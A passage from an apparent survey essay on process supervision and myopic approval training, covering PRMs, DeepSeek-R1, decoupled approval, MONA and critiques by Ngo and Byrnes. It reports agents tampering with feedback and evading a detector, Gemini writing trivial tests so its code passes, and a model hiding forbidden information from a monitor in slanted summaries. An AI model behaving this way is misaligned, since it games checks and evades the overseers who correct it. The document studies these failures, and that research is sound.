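The differences in the third column are small, and a majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four PRMs. Of the four, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels picked answers most accurately, and the one trained on human labels was nearly the worst. But this measure penalises a PRM for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, even though a PRM should reject it. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at 521 such solutions. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data caught 3.8% of the errors on average, and the one trained on human labels caught 38.2%.

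Several published PRMs had come to behave like ORMs. In four of them, the final step, which usually contains the answer, received the lowest score in a solution more than 40% of the time. Multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, also makes little sense for rollout labels, because each label already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. Multiplying them counts the same risk of failure several times. The Qwen researchers found that using only the last step's score worked better.

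To fix this, they kept a solution for training only if the rollouts and a larger language model placed its first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. The resulting 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, while Qwen's ORM of the same size scored 38.9. But when the two models were used to pick among eight solutions and only final answers were checked, they were almost equal, with 69.3% for the PRM and 68.9% for the ORM.

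Ordinary language models can also do the checking. Zheng and colleagues asked general models to review each solution paragraph by paragraph in writing before naming the first error. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9, well above every PRM. A model that writes out its review can redo a calculation before judging it, while a PRM has to score the step at once. In one review, the open model QwQ tested a doubtful trigonometric identity on an angle of 30 degrees, found that the identity failed and correctly located the error.

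Zheng and colleagues say they want models that can find errors automatically so that people can supervise systems at or beyond human level. The stated reasons for the work on rollout labels (Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM and progress rewards) are lower costs, higher accuracy and more efficient training. Zhang and colleagues come closer to the older concern with oversight when they write that plausible but flawed steps undermine trust in a model's reasoning.

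Researchers kept using rollout labels after these findings. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a PRM on soft labels for about 200,000 partial solutions, on the grounds that a label near 0.5 records uncertainty and should influence training less. Zhang and colleagues had argued against soft labels because they often give a correct step less than full marks. *SCAN* (2025) tries to correct for label noise during training and to reduce the compute used for rollouts. Human step labels are still better for training PRMs to find errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatically inferred labels again scored very low on ProcessBench, and the best overall result came from Qwen's PRM, which was trained with a large amount of step-level supervision.

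### DeepSeek's return to final answers

DeepSeek helped develop Math-Shepherd, but a little over a year later it trained its best-known reasoning model without any step-level reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from two rule-based rewards. One was for a correct final answer, judged by comparing it with the known answer or by running the model's code against tests. The other was for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

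For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm made responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, regardless of their individual steps. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to write much longer solutions and to go back and check its work, although nobody had rewarded it for checking.

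DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based". They had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the procedure. They also suspected that teaching the language model human patterns of reasoning would keep it from discovering better ones.

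According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises the R1 report, DeepSeek had further reasons for abandoning PRMs after trying them early on. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Written mathematics divides fairly naturally into steps, but a long chain of thought in which the model tries an idea, reconsiders it and starts again does not. A wrong step that the model later corrects may even be useful to the search.

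Process supervision began partly as a protection against reward hacking. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried about a system that games a measure of results. DeepSeek dropped process supervision because of a different form of reward hacking, in which the system games a learned judge. In mathematics, a program that compares answers is hard to fool about whether the answer is right, but it rewards every faulty solution that happens to end correctly. Zheng and colleagues, writing a month before R1's release, saw their figures on such solutions as evidence of a basic limitation of this kind of training.

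DeepSeek applied some supervision to the reasoning in the final R1 model. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people found the result more readable. They also trained a safety reward model on 106,000 examples marked safe or unsafe, and it evaluated both the reasoning and the final response. Their helpfulness reward model evaluated only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. They used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking.

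### Whether final answers need more data

R1's success raised the question of whether step labels had ever been necessary. The usual argument for them is that a final answer gives too little information about a long series of actions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) tested this argument mathematically in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* by asking how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward for each episode instead of the reward for every step.

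Their method fills in the missing rewards. Given many episodes and their totals, it finds a rule that assigns a reward to each action in such a way that the rewards in an episode add up, as nearly as possible, to the total. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the estimates. The estimated value of a policy is wrong by at most an amount proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

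where H is the number of steps in an episode, n the number of episodes, M the number of reward rules under consideration and δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the situations the policy will meet.

C is the important part. Suppose a game consists of ten choices between left and right, the recorded players chose at random, and you want to evaluate a policy that always goes left. At each choice, the policy goes left twice as often as the players did, so C is 2. But only one recorded game in 1,024 goes left all ten times, so the ratio for whole games is 1,024, and it doubles with every extra choice. Researchers had generally assumed that learning from totals depends on the whole-game ratio, but Jia and colleagues proved that C is enough, with an extra factor that grows more slowly with the number of steps.

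Estimated rewards could be too high for the first half of an episode and too low for the second, and still add up to the correct total. These errors can be detected if many episodes pass through the same position, because different openings lead into it and different endings follow. Errors that cancel in one combination of opening and ending will not cancel in most of the others, so the estimated totals for those episodes will be wrong.

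The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Somebody has collected all the data in advance. The researchers leave learning from fresh attempts, as R1 did, to future work.
- The true reward rule is among those the learner considers.
- The total is the sum of the same step rewards that process supervision would have revealed.

The last assumption excludes the disagreement that matters most for safety. In the pens problem, a careful overseer gives the invented pens a 0, but the solution gets full marks under the answer key, so the total is not the sum of the overseer's ratings. The theorem is about how much data it takes to learn one standard from two kinds of feedback, and it doesn't imply that final answers and an overseer's judgements teach the same standard.

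Another difficulty is that the guarantee becomes very loose for language models, for step rewards as well as for totals. In the left-or-right game, a player can reach the same position by many routes, but a language model's position includes everything it has written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same position. C then becomes as large as the ratio for whole episodes, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss a common algorithm for training language models token by token.

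In a second theorem, which bears directly on rollout labels, Jia and colleagues proved that progress, measured under any prover, is a valid step reward, meaning that the policy with the most total progress also has the best outcomes. The chance of success itself doesn't have this property. For example, a three-step problem might have a familiar method that works 60% of the time and an unfamiliar one that always works if the last step is right. The prover seldom finds that last step, so it succeeds with the unfamiliar method only 10% of the time.

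| Method | Expected chance of success after each step | Sum of the chances | Total progress from a start of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, with the right last step | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

A solver that maximises the sum of the chances chooses the familiar method and fails 40% of the time. With progress as the reward, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the difference between the end and the start, so the solver chooses the method that always works. The theorem holds for any prover because it assumes that the solver eventually finds the best policy. Setlur and colleagues found that the choice of prover strongly affects how quickly a real model improves.

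### Steps that a program can check

Much of the recent interest in step-level rewards concerns agents that use tools, such as programs that book flights or edit code. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so PRMs for these agents estimate an action's worth from the eventual outcome. These PRMs share the main weakness of rollout labels, and unlike in mathematics, the agent can affect the people and systems that determine its reward.

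Bhat also mentions step verifiers trained with formal verification tools instead of human labels. These tools check whether a statement follows from earlier ones by strict logical rules. Their labels would be process-based in content too, because a step's validity would not depend on whether the final answer was right. The steps must be written in, or translated into, a form that the tool can process.

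Bhat's own method, developed at the company CoreThink AI, avoids a learned judge where possible. It builds a program from ten small components, some ordinary code and some small language models, and leaves the main language model unchanged. Each component's output must satisfy a contract. For instance, a request to a tool must match the tool's declared inputs, and any text taken from the user's message must appear there word for word. If an output breaks its contract, the developer knows which step failed.

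The method learns a program by comparing the final output with the correct one and working backwards, deducing from the components' declared inputs and outputs what each earlier stage must have produced. Models of about 30 billion parameters using such programs scored 27.8 points higher on average, on tests of programming and customer-service conversations, than models trained by reinforcement learning on a similar budget. When Bhat replaced the guided search with random choices among programs that fitted together, the typical program's score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%.

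Like Ought in 2022, Bhat argues that knowledge stored in a network's weights is opaque and that nobody can check it step by step. Bhat also objects that a PRM is a learned model that a solver can game, as DeepSeek found. A fixed check is harder to game, but it covers less. Six of the ten components use a language model to make judgements about meaning, such as which tool suits a request. Their contracts catch some bad outputs but don't prove that the rest are right. Bhat makes no claim for tasks such as summarising a text, where quality is a matter of judgement that no contract can specify.

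## Approval in reinforcement learning, from decoupled approval to MONA

Some researchers at DeepMind continued to work on the problem Christiano had started from in 2014, that an agent can interfere with the feedback it learns from. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked how an agent could learn what people want if it can influence every channel they use to tell it. Uesato later led the 2022 mathematics study.

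In TAMER and similar methods, the agent acts and a person rates that action. Suppose one action is to press a button that adds ten points to the next rating. Pressing it earns a high rating, so training makes pressing more likely. Making the agent myopic doesn't help, because the extra points arrive immediately.

If a person instead rated every proposal before the agent acted on it, no action could alter its own rating, but the agent would have to wait for the person at every step. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without the wait. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the overseer about the other, k, which the paper calls the query. Christiano's trainable scheme was similar in that its agent never carried out the proposals the operator scored.

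Training then adjusts the policy using only the query:

θ_new = θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ is the network's settings, α is the size of the adjustment, and d is the rating as it reaches the agent. π(k | s) is the probability that the policy gives to k in situation s, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the change in settings that would make k more likely. If k were always the same as a, this would be the standard rule for training a policy on ratings.

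### Why a constant error cancels

Uesato and colleagues tested the rule on a problem with two actions. The overseer's true approval is 1 for the desired action, here called "working", and 0 for the other, "pressing the button". Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The table assumes the policy is equally likely to choose either action.

| Action taken | Query | True approval of the query | Rating received |
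|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Button | 0 | 0 |
| Button | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Button | Button | 0 | 10 |

Without decoupling, the query is always about the action taken. Working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press the button. With decoupling, all four combinations of action and query are equally likely. Queries about working average 6 and queries about the button average 5. Both averages are five points too high, but working is still ahead by 1, as it is in the overseer's true opinion.

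The general proof is short. Write the rating received as δ(s, k) + c, where δ is the true approval of the query and c is the corruption caused by the action taken. The average update, leaving out α, is then

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

Because c depends on a, which the agent draws independently of k, the second term splits into a product. The factor E[∇ log π(k | s)] is always zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel over all possible queries. The remaining term is the update the agent would get from ratings that nobody could corrupt. This holds only on average, and a large corruption still makes individual updates erratic.

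The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query. An action that raises only its own rating breaks this assumption. For example, an assistant might persuade its users to like flattery, and they would then rate flattery in particular more highly. Uesato and colleagues thought the assumption too strong for many real settings, though they suspected that decoupling might still prevent tampering if the agent was unlikely enough to choose such an action at every step. They also assumed that the overseer's ratings were accurate, but decoupling makes accurate rating harder because the overseer has to imagine the effects of an action the agent didn't take.

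The researchers also wrote a version for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. At any moment, the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently. But both draws follow the same policy, which changes during training, so they can become correlated over time. While the policy favours the button, the agent presses it more often and also asks about it more often, so questions about the button tend to coincide with inflated ratings. The researchers corrected for this by making each update smaller when the query was likely and larger when it was unlikely. In 100 runs of the two-action problem, the agent preferred working more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with this correction, in 15 without it, and in none without decoupling.

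### Feedback made of blocks

The main experiments took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The distance between two blocks in the same world encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing a block.

The overseer was a network trained beforehand on the true rewards. It included no specific penalty for tampering, so it represented a person who can't recognise it. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

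| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopia. An agent trained on approval of its own actions had no reason to seek out the blocks, although it threw them about if it met them on the way to an apple. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of the agent in the last row, which had nothing to gain from tampering. The effect was similar but weaker with Q-learning, where tampering fell from 26% to 12%. The figures are averages over two training runs, and training took around 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

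The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But when the researchers used it as a penalty while training a new agent, that agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to myopia with *MONA*, named after their training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the hack takes at least two steps to earn reward. It is meant to work even if the overseer never notices that anything is wrong.

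In situation sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

and MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. In the first formula, the agent's foresight comes from rewards it receives later. In the second, it comes only from the overseer, so training does not favour a plan for consequences the overseer failed to foresee.

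Suppose an agent can take an honest route or a loophole in a two-step task. The rewards in this table are invented and already include the overseer's approval.

| Route | Reward for step 1 | Reward for step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Loophole | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting favors the loophole, because its total reward is 1.5 and the honest route's is 1.4. MONA favors the honest route because it uses only the first step's reward to choose the first action, and that reward is 0.8 for the honest route and 0.5 for the loophole. Discounting could also make ordinary training favor the honest route, in this case with γ below 0.75. But for any fixed γ above zero, a large enough reward at the second step would make ordinary training favor the loophole again, while under MONA the size of that later reward doesn't affect the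 first choice.

The overseer in this example doesn't need to know about the loophole, as long as the loophole's first step looks a little worse than the honest one, as disabling a safety check for no obvious reason would. If both first steps had earned 0.8, MONA would not have favored either one. An agent that reached the loophole's second step would still take the 1.0, much as the apple-collecting agent threw any block it came across.

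*MONA* states the result as a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent choosing an action can gain from controlling every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent can gain only from controlling its current situation, its current reward and the overseer's approval of its current action. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about that action. Decoupled approval was meant to address part of this problem, but MONA instead trains on ratings of the actions the agent takes.

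### Three tests with the same rewards

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same reward for every step and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its tests the program passed, less a small penalty for length. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, the measured reward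 was lower but the programs were better.

Gemini was already heavily trained on such problems, so the researchers had told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to leave it something to learn. They believe this subtly affected what it explored.

It isn't obvious why MONA should lead to good tests here, since a trivial test can be as correct as a demanding one. In *43*, an episode of an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2025), Lindner said he thought the rating model also slightly favoured more thorough tests, although it was told to judge correctness. He said the team had not tried a version where it judged correctness alone. He considered the preference realistic because a human reviewer would also find ten near-identical tests strange. The result therefore depends partly on the overseer vaguely preferring the honest approach.

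In the second setting, the model assessed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application to leave out one of the applicant's personal characteristics, and a monitor penalised any reference to that characteristic. It then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the forbidden characteristic predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

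The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using the forbidden characteristic, but rarely set off the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. When the researchers changed only the forbidden characteristic in the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model's score stayed about the same, and was roughly the best possible without using the characteristic.

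The monitor mattered less than one might expect. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded open references to the characteristic, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention the characteristic before training. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that a monitor's pressure causes them.

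The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a short horizon and accurate approval, it pushed in one box and stopped, while with a long horizon it blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but even with large errors it performed well at some horizon without blocking the camera.

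A further setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but never settled on one, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### Approval computed from outcomes

The method's safety depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application, and used the result as the approval for the rewriting. Although the frozen copy could not learn to cooperate, the model in training learned to slant its summaries so that the copy reached the profitable decision, and the forbidden information reappeared in them.

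This is very close to the rollout labels of Math-Shepherd, which *MONA* cites among the methods it rules out, because approval should not depend on observing an action's consequences. It describes six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally, and approves of the action if it would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
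3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result becomes the approval.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the final reward becomes the approval. This is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

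The main language-model experiments used the second way, which the researchers expect will often be the right one. A prediction market is riskier because it pays traders for predicting the outcome correctly. In the loan task, traders might notice the slanted summary and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the designers would object.

The paper's theorems about performance have the same limitation. One shows that if the approval equals the exact future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. But if the reward has a loophole, the best possible policy exploits it, so this approval would train the agent to exploit it too. The other theorem, which is more useful, shows that if the approval equals the future reward a human expert would earn, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, whereas imitation can at best match the expert.

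*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to explore the range between these kinds of approval. Heath first checked the data DeepMind had released for a neural-network version of the task. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never blocked it and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath thus confirmed the published contrast from the original data, without a new training run.

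Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One model predicted the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it was part of the hack, and the agent's reward was the difference. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since his runs had at most 3,072 steps and the original had about a million. With so little training, the agent also had little chance to learn the hack, which involves two boxes, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The learned overseer was also trained on labelled examples of the hack, which MONA is supposed not to need.

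### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit inside one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which the length penalty was meant to discourage. Flattering a user in a single reply is another example. Lindner argues that such hacks are easier to catch, because an agent has fewer ways to fool an overseer in one step than over many. Designers must therefore keep each step small enough to judge, but according to the paper, nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

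The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies the overseer can't understand. The paper's example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it, because no overseer would have predicted how useful it was.

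Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was less damaging than it looks. Lee did not dismiss the move, and the commentators began to see its point after it was played. Other surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people after about ten more moves, in a game of around 200. Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to see how far it would surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He expected such a program to miss some exceptional moves but still become much better than its overseer, because he often sees research proposals from students that he can judge but would not have come up with.

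The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still find and fix those systems' reward hacks. They advised more monitoring instead, but warned against training on the monitor's reports, since an agent may then learn to evade the monitor.

### Ngo's argument from equivalence

Richard Ngo, a co-author of the paper on decoupled approval, argued in 2020 that myopic training has large drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. The overseer has to rate each action before seeing its results, and so must foresee every mechanism the agent is supposed to use. They can't wait to judge a speech by the audience's reaction, or a business idea by how the business did. Ngo estimated that AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if people had needed to understand the merits of each of its moves before rewarding it.

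He also pointed out that any table of approvals can be turned into rewards for an ordinary agent. If M(s, a) is the approval of action a in situation s, and s′ is the next situation, the reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

In the two-step example with γ = 1, the honest route's first reward becomes 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and its second stays at 0.6, for a total of 0.8. The loophole's rewards become 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 and 1.0, for a total of 0.5. An ordinary agent trained on these rewards takes the honest route, as the MONA agent did. Ngo concluded that the same kinds of thinking succeed under either form of training, so a myopically trained agent may well make long-term plans. He acknowledged that the equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with the training process, but thought an agent was unlikely to find a way to do so by chance unless it already wanted to.

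Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, agreed that myopic training does not necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. He asked why anyone would want the conversion, since an overseer who has rated every action has already worked out which ones deserve credit. He thought reward and approval differ in what happens when people get them slightly wrong. A slightly wrong reward, such as points for collecting berries, can make it worthwhile for an agent to seize control of everything that might interfere, while slightly wrong approval seldom does, because a person who saw the agent start to seize control would disapprove.

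In Ngo's hardest case, a system writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue, and so imagines the propaganda, is swayed by it and rates the paragraph a little higher. If the overseer's prediction is too vague to include the propaganda, Ngo argued, it will also be too vague for engineering, where an overseer has to know which nuts and bolts a rocket will need months before anyone fits them.

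When Filan raised the novel, Lindner accepted that a policy of this kind could earn the highest possible approval. He doubted that training would find it, because the agent would already need to be planning against its overseer, and the small improvements that training rewards don't lead to such planning. Filan thought the danger lay in an overseer foreseeing a good-looking outcome but not how the agent will bring it about, since an overseer who doesn't foresee the outcome gives no credit for it, and one who sees the whole scheme rejects it. For instance, the agent might propose to set up a company, and the overseer might be able to predict its profits but not its methods. Lindner agreed that approval of this sort includes the expected outcome in the present rating. He thought such cases unusual, and said that his team had no general way of avoiding them.

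The experiments support Ngo on one point. Shah had suggested that an overseer could wait until the end of an episode and then rate each action separately. Ngo objected that this would restore the reward for manipulation, since an overseer won over by the ending would approve of every step that led to it. The loan experiment with the frozen copy tested a method similar to Shah's, and the hack reappeared.

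### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, favoured a similar scheme, which he called process-based supervision. Byrnes published an assessment of it in 2023, after a long exchange in which he learned he had misunderstood it. In this scheme, an AI system thinks about a project in a sealed environment, without internet access or human contact, and prints the next step it proposes. Occasionally, people pick a printout at random, study the proposal and rate how good it looks, without waiting to see what it leads to. Their rating trains only the thinking that produced that printout. The thinking may go on for hours and be completely unreadable, whereas Ought's essay called for small components that people could understand.

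Byrnes granted that this removes a system's incentive to gain money or influence in the real world, because training never rewards it for doing better as a result. The system would still learn to make its printouts persuasive, and perhaps misleading where the auditors can't check. He thought this was much less dangerous than learning to seize power.

Byrnes expected the loss of performance to be very large for advanced systems. Suppose a system is designing an aeroplane and proposes an email asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. The question may be the right one, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from many similar questions that lead nowhere. The system also has no goal of making the aeroplane fly. Byrnes compared it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge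 that single email. He argued that unless the auditors redo much of the project themselves, the training doesn't favour the steps that move it forward. He allowed that the systems of 2023 might lose no performance or even gain some, as Lightman and colleagues reported for mathematics that year.

Byrnes's other objection was that training could give a system long-term goals. To predict how auditors will rate a proposal, the system has to predict what they think will happen next, and he expected it to end up caring about the future to some degree. In ordinary circumstances those longer-term desires would help it earn good ratings, so training would strengthen them. They might first conflict with the ratings when the system had a real opportunity to act on its own, and by then a low rating would come too late. Karnofsky was more hopeful that removing the incentive for real-world power-seeking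 would be a large part of the solution. Byrnes's argument assumes systems that learn mainly by reinforcement and plan with a model of the world. He was less worried about systems that learn almost entirely by imitating human writing, though he doubted these would become powerful enough. *MONA* acknowledges that its method removes an incentive but does not guarantee what the agent will want.

### Where the idea came from

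When *MONA* appeared, Byrnes asked its authors whether this was the idea he had learned from Karnofsky, who he believed had it from Christiano. One author said it was, and was "pretty sure" of having got it from Christiano or his blog posts, and also from Uesato, who had it from Christiano. The other authors had learned it from this author or from Uesato. The papers agree with these recollections. Uesato and colleagues cite three of Christiano's essays on approval-direction and thank him for extensive discussions. *MONA* cites the 2014 essay as having a similar aim and thanks Uesato for conversations about process supervision.

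The same author said the paper was partly meant to distinguish the idea from other work called process supervision. *MONA* argues that step-level rewards don't prevent reward hacking if ordinary reinforcement learning then adds them up over the episode, because the agent learns a process that looks good and also leads to high reward at the end. In its experiments, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hacked their rewards, even though those rewards were step-level.

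Byrnes, who had not read the mathematics papers of 2022 and 2023, asked whether they used this mixture and whether they were mainly about capabilities. The author replied that this was basically right. That is too simple about the mixture, because one of the 2022 methods treated every step as its own episode, so no later reward counted toward it, and the 2023 study never used its step-level rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. The description better fits the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, which add a score for each step to the usual reward for a correct final answer.
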